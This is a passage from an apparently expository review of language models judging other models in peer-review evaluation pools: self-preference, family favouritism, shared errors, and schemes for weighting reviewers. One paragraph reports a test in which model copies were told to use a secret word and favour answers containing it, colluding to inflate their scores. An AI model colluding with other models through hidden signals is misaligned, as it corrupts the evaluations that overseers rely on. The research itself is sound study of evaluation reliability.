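General models sometimes fail as judges for equally practical reasons. Biskupski and Kleber had to drop OpenAI's o1, o1-mini and o3-mini because content filters blocked the harmful material they were supposed to judge. Gemini 1.5 Pro often made small formatting errors in its verdicts, which the researchers' program had to correct. These problems are weak evidence of how well the models answer ordinary questions.

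### What the exceptions have in common

Early studies suggested a general gap between producing good answers and recognising them. West, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, found that models could match or beat people at producing text and images but did worse than people on tests of understanding. Oh and colleagues, in *The Generative AI Paradox on Evaluation*, found that models were less accurate at marking trivia answers than at giving them. In *MR-GSM8K*, Zeng and colleagues (2023) asked models to mark solutions to school mathematics problems and find the first mistake. Several models trained to solve such problems were poor at marking the solutions.

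The first two results don't contradict the ranking-level link, which depends only on the models' order. *MR-GSM8K* challenges the link more, because it found large differences in marking ability among models that were all fairly good at solving problems.

The gap has since narrowed on some tasks with checkable answers, such as finding the planted errors in *TrussTutor-Bench*.

In most of the remaining exceptions, the judge has to supply or guess the standard. A model can check every fact in an answer correctly and still misjudge which missing condition matters most, how much credit a partial answer deserves, or whether experts care more about a proposal's originality or its chance of success. General ability predicts judging ability better when the verdict depends on whether a fact or a calculation is right.

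Even then, a weaker model can judge better than stronger ones. Tu and colleagues also tested six judges on 140 answers to competition mathematics problems, half of them correct. When the judges saw only the answers, GPT-4o was right 96% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 64% and DeepSeek-V3.1 59%. Qwen3-14B, which they class as weak, was right 80% of the time. Nearly all of Claude's and DeepSeek's mistakes were wrong answers that they accepted, so excessive strictness can't explain their low scores.

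This may be because the judges, like the reviewers in *PiCO*, had to give a verdict without first writing out their reasoning. A model that solves hard problems by reasoning at length loses much of its advantage when it can't do so.

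## Do models favour their own kind, and what does that do to the scores?

Most models favour their own answers and those of related models, though by very different amounts. In peer review, this bias can raise a model's score, and therefore its weight as a judge, without improving its answers or verdicts.

*Self-preference* is a reviewer's tendency to favour its own answers, or those of closely related models, beyond their quality. If a pool allows self-review, a model's votes for itself form a separate part of its response score:

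Gⱼ = Nⱼⱼ · wⱼ + Σₛ Nⱼₛ · wₛ

Nⱼₛ is the number of votes that reviewer *s* gives model *j*, and the sum now covers only the other reviewers. If model *j*'s votes for itself raise its weight wⱼ, those votes also count for more. Banning self-review removes Nⱼⱼ · wⱼ, but any extra votes from related models remain in the sum.

Shared errors can have the same effect without any favouritism. Suppose A, B and C are related models and D is not. Each answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, but A, B and C give the same wrong answers to the same 20 questions, while D gets a different 20 wrong. Every reviewer votes for the answer that matches its own, and declares a tie if both or neither do. When A faces D, B and C vote for A on all 40 questions where one of the two is wrong, including the 20 where A is wrong and D is right. D receives no votes, although it answers as many questions correctly as A. The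 three related models end up with equal high scores and D with zero, so weights that follow the scores fit them perfectly. This is the two-camp problem with a larger camp that forms only because its members make the same mistakes.

### Measurements in peer-review pools

Ning and colleagues measured self-preference with the *preference gap*, which they took from *PRE*:

PG(i, j) = Pᵢ(i > j) − Pⱼ(i > j)

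Pᵢ(i > j) is how often model *i* picks its own answer over model *j*'s, and Pⱼ(i > j) is how often *j* picks *i*'s answer over its own. If *i* picks its own answer 70% of the time and *j* picks *i*'s answer 40% of the time, the gap is 0.3. Ning and colleagues found severe bias among the seven models shown in the paper, especially in ChatGLM-6B and MPT-7B, which often favoured themselves on all three question sets.

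A positive gap doesn't show which of the two models is biased. Without ties, PG(i, j) and PG(j, i) are always equal, so any difference between them comes from how often each model declares a tie. Poor judging can also produce a gap. If *i* picks winners by tossing a coin and *j* correctly gives *i* 20% of the wins, the gap is 0.3 even though neither model favours itself.

After fitting the weights, Ning and colleagues calculated the gap again, with each win rate multiplied by the reviewer's weight:

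wᵢ · Pᵢ(i > j) − wⱼ · Pⱼ(i > j)

(The second win rate here is *j*'s, as in the original gap.) They found that the gaps shrank and concluded that the weights reduce bias. But multiplying by small weights shrinks the gap by arithmetic alone. If both weights are 0.3, a gap of 0.3 becomes 0.09 even though no verdict has changed. Unequal weights can even create a gap. If both models agree that *i* wins 60% of the time, weights of 1 and 0.5 produce a gap of 0.3.

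A low weight reduces a biased reviewer's influence on the ranking, and *PiCO* eventually removes both ChatGLM and MPT as reviewers. But the five remaining reviewers are always GPT-3.5 and four models built on Meta's LLaMA. When self-review is excluded, only LLaMA-based reviewers judge comparisons between GPT-3.5 and one of the other four. GPT-3.5 was people's favourite, but it ranked below all four on two of the three question sets. Preferences shared by the four could explain this, but so could a general preference for longer answers.

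In *UPME*, Zhang and colleagues measured the association between reviewers' choices and self-preference with the phi coefficient, a correlation between two yes-or-no variables. It was 0.257 under plain peer review and 0.076 under *UPME*, which could be chance (p = 0.06). *UPME*'s score formula already excludes self-review, and in the paper's example of self-preference, GPT-4o mini preferred an answer from GPT-4o, a related model, to one from Claude 3.5 Sonnet that people thought better.

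The number of wrong choices that Zhang and colleagues attribute to self-preference fell by 43%, from 226 to 129. However, their various accuracy figures imply that mistakes of all kinds fell by between a third and two-thirds, so self-preference may have fallen mainly because reviewers made fewer mistakes overall. The fitted weights probably contributed nothing, since a weight changes how much a verdict counts but not the verdict itself. The improvement more likely came from the new questions and scoring criteria.

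Related models can also agree with each other as judges, whichever model wrote the answers. AlignEval, a test by Liu and colleagues, scores models on how well their verdicts match those of a reference judge. When GPT-4o was the reference judge, an earlier version of GPT-4o ranked second of 23 models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked tenth. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the reference, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first and the earlier GPT-4o tied for seventh. Related models in a peer-review pool could support one another's verdicts in the same way.

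### How much self-preference is deserved?

A model that writes the better answer should prefer it, so frequent votes for itself aren't necessarily a sign of bias. Early studies had trouble separating bias from justified preference. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that the better a model recognised its own text, the more it favoured that text, but they tested this on news summaries, which have no answer key.

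In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025), eleven models compared their own answers to mathematics, multiple-choice and programming problems with those of seven other models. On mathematics problems where only one of the two answers was correct, Qwen 2.5 72B was right 97% of the time when it preferred its own. But when its own answer was the wrong one, it still preferred that answer 86% of the time. Stronger models made fewer mistakes, but when they were wrong, they tended to prefer their own answers more often. Having the judges write out their reasoning before giving a verdict reduced this tendency.

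Chen and colleagues also report that better answerers are better judges, with Pearson correlations between 0.71 and 0.90, but every pair included the judge's own answer. Suppose each judge always picks its own answer, and its opponents solve half the problems, independently of the judge. A judge that solves 80% of the problems will then be right in 80% of the pairs with one correct answer, and a judge that solves 40% will be right in 40% of them. Answering and judging would be perfectly correlated even if no judge compared the answers. Real judges didn't always pick their own answers, but these correlations are still poor evidence of how well they judge answers from other models, which is what peer review requires.

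A judge may also prefer its own wrong answer because it can't tell which answer is right. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. A judge that picks the replacement just as often isn't favouring itself. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained after subtracting this baseline. In the same experiments on news summaries, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 picked their own inferior summaries 18 to 23 percentage points less often than other models' inferior summaries.

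Some larger models favoured themselves. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, Llama 3.3 70B picked its own wrong answers 23 points more often than other models' wrong answers, and for Qwen 2.5 72B the gap was 19 points. The method may miss favouritism towards models from the judge's own family, because the replacement answers could come from that family too.

These results suggest that banning self-review would prevent only a small share of bad verdicts. A reviewer that can't tell its own answer is wrong will often vote for another model's wrong answer too. Roytburg and colleagues got similar results when they replaced the judge's answer only with others that reached the same wrong answer, as models with shared errors would.

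### Differences between models and families

Current models still favour themselves. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 medical questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question, with the names hidden. The table compares the average rank that each model gave its own answers with the average rank that the other seven gave them. Rank 1 is the best. (The first two columns of figures are calculated from the published average ranks and win rates.)

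| Model | Rank from itself | Rank from the other seven | Published difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.6 | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | 1.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | 0.68 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | 0.73 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 |

Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other models did, by 1.22 places on average. Ansari and colleagues note that the size of the bias doesn't follow the quality of the answers. But Claude Opus 5 is hard to compare with the rest, because the others already ranked it so highly that it could rise only about one place, and it rose nearly that much. Doctors haven't finished reviewing the answers, so some models may have been right to rank themselves higher.

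GPT-5.6 Sol ranks fourth if models' rankings of their own answers count, and fifth, behind Claude Sonnet 5, if they don't. Hiding which model wrote each answer made little difference to the average bias, which was 1.24 places with names hidden and 1.15 with names shown on the same questions. The judges are therefore probably responding to something in the answers themselves, such as style, and the anonymity that *PiCO* relies on offers little protection against this bias.

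Judges from the same family ranked their family's two answers 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. Ansari and colleagues caution that this average includes each model's ranking of its own answer, so it doesn't isolate favouritism towards a relative. But the two published averages allow a rough separation. Compared with judges from other families, suppose a model ranks its own answer *x* places higher and its relative's answer *y* places higher. Then

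(x + y)/2 = 1.27 and x − y/7 = 1.22

because the relative is one of the seven other judges behind the 1.22 figure. The solution is about 1.4 for *x* and 1.2 for *y*, so the models seem to have favoured their relatives almost as much as themselves.

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) measured family preference among older open models from four families, with no model reviewing its own answers. They compared how different judges treated the same family's answers. The more obvious measure, how much more a judge supports its own family's answers than other families' answers, had a correlation of 0.95 with answer quality across the four families. Qwen wrote the best answers, for example, so even a fair Qwen judge would support them more.

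| Family that wrote the answers | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other three judges |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% |

All four judges favoured answers from their own model family, by between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points. The preference was just as strong after the researchers accounted for human opinions of the answers, so a real difference in quality is unlikely to explain it. The figures may be too low, because judges changed their verdict more than half the time when the answers swapped places, and the researchers counted those cases as ties.

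Judges may favour their own family partly because its text is more familiar. Text from their own family was more predictable to the judges, which gave each token about twice the probability on average. Accounting for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%, though Awuni and colleagues stress that this doesn't prove familiarity causes the preference.

*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) finds that every model it tests favours its own answers on tasks with images, although GPT-4o does so relatively little. Of the 12 scores that measure how Qwen-based models treat one another, nine are positive, which suggests that they favour their own family. However, 12 coin tosses would give nine or more heads about 7% of the time.

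Models from different companies can also resemble one another. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Struber and colleagues (2025) measure the similarity between two models by how much their mistakes overlap, after adjusting for chance. They find that judges favour models similar to themselves, and that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. This is a particular problem for weighting by score, which gives the strongest reviewers the most influence. If those reviewers also make the most similar mistakes, their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right.

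### What the remedies leave unsolved

Excluding self-review is easy and removes the most direct way for a model to raise its own score. But related models can still favour one another, and the estimate from the medical study suggests that this favouritism is nearly as strong as self-favouritism. Shared errors also remain, as in the example with A, B, C and D, where no model reviewed itself.

Excluding every reviewer related to either model in a pair can leave very few reviewers. In *UPME*'s pool of six, only Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.2 could judge GPT-4o against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Llama was one of the weakest judges. No reviewer could judge A against D. Different pairs would also have different reviewers, so a model's score would depend partly on which reviewers remained after the exclusions. Family names also don't show every relationship between models. Vicuna and Alpaca, for example,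 are based on LLaMA but were trained on text from OpenAI's models.

Mixing families keeps all the reviewers and lets their preferences partly cancel out. If a panel had one equally weighted judge from each of the four families in Awuni and colleagues' study, each family would receive a quarter of its own judge's extra support. That would add 2.1 percentage points for Gemma and 0.9 for Llama, a much smaller difference than a panel dominated by one family could produce. Panels in which one judge was related to one of the candidates changed 18.5% of the outcomes compared with this balanced panel. Favouritism probably doesn't explain all of those changes, because removing one family from the balanced panel changed between 2% and 13% of outcomes.

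Weighting judges by score can upset this balance. If Qwen's judge had twice the weight of every other judge because Qwen wrote the best answers, Qwen's advantage from its own judge would rise from 1.9 points to 3.0, while Gemma's would fall from 2.1 to 1.7. Qwen would gain these extra points even if its judge were no more accurate than the others.

Mixing families also doesn't help with mistakes that all the families make. Awuni and colleagues cite Kohli's 2026 paper on such correlated errors, *Nine judges, two effective votes*. New reviewers from other families would help D against A only if they could answer the 20 questions that A, B and C all got wrong.

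## How else can reviewers be weighted, and does weighting by score do better?

The simplest alternative to weighting reviewers by score is to give each an equal vote, which requires no assumption about which ones judge well. Few papers on systems that weight by score report how equal votes would have done. In the clearest comparison, weighting brought the models' ratings closer to the human ones but didn't change the models' order. Other methods don't use a reviewer's own answers and instead set its weight by an exam, by how steady its verdicts are, or by how well its verdicts agree with those of other reviewers.

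### Win rates against equal votes

Li and colleagues tested *PRD*, which weights reviewers by win rate, with five models from 2023 and 80 open-ended questions. The table compares the resulting Elo ratings with ratings from human comparisons of the same answers.

| Model | Equal votes | Weighted by win rate | Human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1165 | 1213 | 1236 |
| Claude | 1104 | 1125 | 1127 |
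| Vicuna | 930 | 912 | 920 |
| GPT-3.5 | 919 | 894 | 868 |
| PaLM-2 | 881 | 856 | 847 |

Weighting cut the average error from 38 points to 14, but it didn't improve the ranking, because equal votes had already put all five models in the same order as humans did. Li and colleagues take the weighted ranking's match with the human order as support for their assumption that better answerers are better judges, but the match is a weak test of that assumption because equal votes produced it too.

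The gain in the ratings is mostly a matter of spacing. Reviewers that often guess pull every model's win rate towards 50%, so equal votes squeeze the ratings together. Multiplying each equal-vote rating's distance from 1,000 by 1.4 reduces the average error to 15 points, almost as low as with weights. (Finding the 1.4 takes human ratings, so this isn't a practical method.)

Two smaller tests also favoured weighting, by narrow margins. In a test with Vicuna, GPT-3.5 and Zephyr, equal votes wrongly ranked Zephyr first. Weighted votes ranked Vicuna first, as people did, but by only 4 points. When the reviewers compared GPT-3.5's answers with Vicuna's, weighting raised their accuracy from 43.75% to 46.25%, or two more questions out of 80.

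The weights were very uneven. GPT-4 had 48.8% of the total and Claude had 37.7%, while the published win rates imply about 5% for GPT-3.5 and nothing for PaLM-2. Yet Claude agreed with people slightly less often than GPT-3.5 did, on 60.7% of comparisons compared with 62.1%. That difference could easily be chance, but it doesn't justify giving Claude seven times as much weight as GPT-3.5.

### AutoBench and EigenBench

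Two systems from 2025 also weight reviewers by score. *AutoBench* (Loi, Muià and colleagues, 2025) ran 12 open models, most of them small, through 40 rounds. In each round, one model wrote a question, all 12 answered it, and all 12 graded every answer from 1 to 5. A reviewer's weight was the average grade its own answers had received so far, divided by the sum of all the models' averages.

This rule gives the reviewers nearly equal weights, because even a bad model gets a fairly high average score. The final scores ranged from 3.58 to 4.17, which gives weights between 7.8% and 9.0%, compared with 8.3% for an equal share. Llama 3.2 1B, which scores 8% on the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro, has 86% as much weight as gpt-oss-20b, which scores 73%. Using the final weights instead of equal ones could change a model's score by at most about 0.05 points.

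Loi and colleagues compared the full panel with gpt-oss-20b judging alone. The panel's ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.78 with MMLU-Pro, compared with 0.61 for the single judge's. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the correlations were 0.63 and 0.59. This is evidence for using many reviewers with nearly equal votes. They didn't test exactly equal votes, but the result would probably have been much the same because the weights were already so similar.

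Chang, Piff and colleagues (2025), in *EigenBench*, rank models on traits such as kindness, using a written list of criteria that only the judges see. They fit a statistical model to the judges' pairwise choices and turn it into a table of trust, in which Tᵢⱼ is the share of judge *i*'s trust that goes to model *j*. The scores then satisfy

tⱼ = Σᵢ tᵢTᵢⱼ

so a judge's trust counts in proportion to its own score, as in EigenTrust. The premise is that a model which behaves more in line with the criteria is also a better judge of whether others do. In a footnote, Chang and colleagues doubt that this holds for every trait. Kind models are probably better at recognising kindness, they write, but plainspoken models may be no better at recognising plain speech.

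Chang and colleagues checked the method on GPQA with 15 models and no answer key. The ranking put 12 of the 105 pairs of models in the wrong order, far better than chance. But the test favoured the premise, because the judge picked between two of the four options, which is nearly the same task as answering the question. They don't report what equal weights would have given, and here too the weights were fairly even, from 4.8% to 7.6%.

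The total weight that above-average reviewers hold beyond an equal share is one measure of how heavily a system relies on the consistency assumption. This extra weight is about 1% of all the weight in *AutoBench*, 5% in *EigenBench*'s GPQA test and 47% in *PRD*. Good results from the first two therefore provide little evidence on whether strong weighting by score works.

*EigenBench* also tested collusion by placing up to five copies of a model alongside three ordinary competitors and instructing the copies to use a secret word and to prefer any answer containing it. The copies' scores rose quickly as their number grew, even though they didn't always favour one another as instructed.

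### Setting reviewers an exam

An exam measures judging ability directly. Chu, Ai and colleagues (2024), in *PRE*, had people compare answers from three models and then asked 11 candidate reviewers to compare the same answers. A candidate that agreed with people more than 60% of the time became a reviewer, with weight

w = log(p / (1 − p))

where *p* is its rate of agreement. A reviewer at 50% would get no weight, one at 70% gets 0.85 and one at 90% gets 2.20, so the last outvotes two reviewers at 70%. If reviewers make mistakes independently, and are equally likely to err in either direction, no other weights give a better chance of a correct verdict.

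The main test used 100 news articles to summarise and 100 questions without short factual answers. *PRE* agreed with people on 74.4% of summary comparisons and 78.4% of answer comparisons, slightly more than GPT-4 alone (73.7% and 78.2%). On the summaries, Chu and colleagues also tried removing the pass mark or making all the weights equal. Results became noticeably worse only when they did both. This makes sense because, without a pass mark, the formula still gives almost no weight to a reviewer close to guessing, and once the pass mark has removed such reviewers, equal weights do about as well as unequal ones.

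The exam also identifies good judges that write poor answers. FastChat-T5-3B, which *PiCO* eliminated as a reviewer, ranked 25th of 28 models on Chatbot Arena at the time. It agreed with people on 69% of the summary comparisons, more than Claude-1 (67%), which ranked second. For the nine models on that leaderboard, the calculated Spearman correlation between answering rank and judging accuracy is about 0.42 on summaries and 0.62 on questions. (For two of them, the leaderboard lists a larger version.) Without FastChat-T5, the correlation for summaries is 0.83, so one unusual model can make weighting by score much less reliable.

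### Choosing reviewers without human labels

The human labels for the exam cost about $115, according to Chen, Su and colleagues (2024), in *An Automatic and Cost-Efficient Peer-Review Framework for Language Generation Evaluation*. Their system, Auto-PRE, replaces the exam with three automatic tests that together cost less than a dollar:

- *Consistency.* The reviewer should prefer the same answer when the two swap places.
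- *Self-confidence.* It should be more confident about easy comparisons than hard ones. An easy pair might have answers from GPT-4 and a much weaker model, and a hard pair answers from GPT-4 and Claude.
- *Pertinence.* It should prefer a plain answer to the question over a well-written answer to a different one, such as an explanation of Buddhism when the question was about Christianity.

The table shows how often each set of reviewers agreed with people when comparing pairs of answers.

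| Reviewers | Summaries (%) | Questions (%) | Dialogue (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 73.7 | 78.2 | 80.9 | 77.6 |
| All seven candidates | 74.0 | 75.4 | 74.1 | 74.5 |
| Those that passed the human exam | 74.2 | 78.0 | 80.9 | 77.7 |
| Those that passed Auto-PRE's tests | 74.1 | 78.2 | 81.6 | 78.0 |

Choosing reviewers with the automatic tests worked as well as choosing them with the human exam. Both worked better than using every candidate, though only by 0.1 or 0.2 points on summaries, and neither did much better than GPT-4 alone. On the questions, only GPT-4 and ChatGLM-Pro passed all three automatic tests, and they were the two most accurate judges in the pool.

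The three tests together worked better than any one alone. On the questions, the consistency test admitted GPT-3.5, which agreed with people 61% of the time, but excluded FastChat-T5, which agreed with them 65% of the time. The self-confidence test then removed GPT-3.5. Auto-PRE still relies on some human judgment, because Chen and colleagues used Chatbot Arena's ranking, along with model size, to decide which pairs of answers were easy.

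Consistency is a useful sign of accuracy when judges differ widely. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested eight judges on LLMBar, which checks whether a judge can tell which answer follows the instructions. The correlation between a judge's accuracy and how often its verdict changed when the order of the answers was swapped was −0.957. Some of that correlation is automatic, since a judge that picks a different answer after the swap must be wrong in one of the two orders.

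But a judge can be consistent and still be wrong. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (September 2026) had Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B each score 300 answers three times. Llama gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen for 92.3%. Yet their scores had Pearson correlations of only 0.275 and 0.340 with the average human rating. Disagreement among the nine human raters can't explain the low correlations, because their ratings had an average correlation of 0.967 with one another.

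Tiwari repeated the same prompt, which is an easier test of consistency than Auto-PRE's swap. The answers came from a version of GPT-2, a very small model, so the correlations might differ for better answers. The objection still applies to the swap, because a judge that always picks the longer answer would be perfectly consistent on it.

### Estimating reliability from agreement

Another way to avoid human labels is to work out how accurate the judges are from how often they agree. The standard method dates from 1979 and takes its name from its inventors, Dawid and Skene. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) applies it to language models. It treats the right verdict on each item as unknown and estimates a *confusion matrix* for each judge, which is a table of how often the judge gives each verdict when each verdict is the right one. The probability that verdict *k* is right is then

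P(k | votes) ∝ pₖ · Πⱼ πⱼ(k, vⱼ)

Here pₖ is how common *k* is overall, vⱼ is judge *j*'s verdict, and πⱼ(k, vⱼ) is the probability that judge *j* gives that verdict when *k* is right. The calculation usually starts from the majority verdicts, estimates the confusion matrices from them, updates the probabilities and repeats until the values stop changing. If there are two equally common verdicts and each judge is equally likely to err in either direction, the method amounts to *PRE*'s weighted vote, with *p* estimated from agreement instead of an exam.

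It may seem odd that agreement can reveal accuracy, but three judges are enough. Suppose judges 1 and 2 agree on 74% of items, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. If cⱼ stands for 2pⱼ − 1, where pⱼ is a judge's accuracy, and mistakes are independent, then two judges who agree at rate *a* satisfy 2a − 1 = c₁c₂. The three products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. So c₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, which makes judge 1 right 90% of the time. The other two come out at 80% and 70%. (Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% fit equally well, so the method has to assume that the judges are better than chance.)

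This method doesn't use the judges' own answers, so a model like FastChat-T5 can get a high weight. Its weakness is that it assumes the judges' errors are independent. Suppose judges 1 and 2 are copies of the same model and are right 70% of the time, while judge 3 is right 90% of the time. The copies always agree with each other, and each agrees with judge 3 on 66% of items. The same calculation would then estimate the copies' accuracy at 100% and judge 3's at only 66%.

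*Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) develops a version for pairwise comparisons called BT-σ. Its formula is nearly the same as that of the model by Xu and colleagues, but it divides the difference in quality between two texts by the judge's noise instead of multiplying it by the judge's reliability. BT-σ can also use the probabilities that judges attach to their choices instead of only the verdicts.

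On standard sets of machine-written text with human ratings, BT-σ consistently beat plain averaging, and it also beat using human labels to adjust each judge's probabilities. This is some of the best evidence that unequal weights can help without labels, and it doesn't involve the consistency assumption. Qian and colleagues found that the estimated noise closely tracked how often a judge's preferences formed a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. This is again a measure of consistency, and a judge that always prefers the longer text would do perfectly on it.

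Shared mistakes put a limit on all of these methods. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. If φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, *k* judges are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. On the main dataset φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 2.2 votes, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than about 2.6. The majority was right 72% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Dawid–Skene and weighting by accuracy closed at most 11% of such gaps, even with access to the correct answers.

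Kohli concludes that the problem is the judges, not how they are combined. That is mostly right, but choosing one judge is also a form of weighting, and it did far better on one dataset. Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone scored 84.2% there, compared with 77.7% for the panel, which closes nearly half the gap. On the main dataset, the best judge was a different model, Qwen3-32B, and it did no better than the panel. Finding the right judge for a task therefore requires some labels from that task.

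*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) uses agreement more cautiously. It screens judges for an AI tutor in dental hygiene partly by how closely their scores match those of two commercial models. Judges with the same bias can agree and still be wrong, so the procedure only produces a shortlist. The final choice will depend on a comparison with experts, which has not yet been done.

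### When is a small labelled sample worth more?

A few dozen labelled comparisons can tell more about who judges well than the models' answer scores do. Suppose the reviewers' true judging accuracies have an average of *p* and a standard deviation of *S*. If each reviewer judges *n* labelled pairs, its exam result will have a correlation of about *r* with its true accuracy when

n = (p(1 − p) / S²) × (r² / (1 − r²))

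In *PRE*'s pool of 11 models, *p* was about 0.61 and *S* about 0.083 on both tasks. Only about 7 labelled pairs would be enough to match the correlation of 0.42 between leaderboard rank and judging accuracy, and about 22 would be enough to match the correlation of 0.62. A correlation of 0.9 would require about 150. These figures are rough because they treat rank correlations as ordinary correlations and the labelled pairs as independent.

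The sample can be small because every reviewer can take the same exam. A hundred labels provide a hundred test questions for every reviewer, and a new model can take the exam without any new labels. The same hundred labels would be far too few to rank 11 models directly, since there are 55 pairs and each would get about two labels. On a very short exam, a reviewer may get every question right, which would give it an infinite weight under *PRE*'s formula, so it is safer to cap the weights or use the exam only to exclude bad reviewers.

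When the reviewers are close in ability, an exam has to be longer and helps less. If *p* is 0.7 and *S* is only 0.03, reaching a correlation of 0.8 takes more than 400 labelled pairs. Equal votes are probably better in that case, because the reviewers should get nearly equal weights anyway.

With more labels, weights can also change from one item to the next. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) trains a separate program for each judge, task and criterion to predict whether the judge's score will be close to a human expert's, then chooses and weights the judges for each item. Such a system could use the question-level link between answering and judging.

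An exam needs more labelled pairs when people disagree about the right verdict. If two labellers agree at rate *a* and make independent mistakes, it needs about 1/(2a − 1) times as many pairs as it would with perfect labels. At 90% agreement, that is only a quarter more. The AI safety researchers in *TASTE* at first agreed with one another on 53% of comparisons, and at that rate an exam needs about 17 times as many pairs. An exam that needs 22 pairs with perfect labels would then need more than 350, each taking several minutes of an expert's time.
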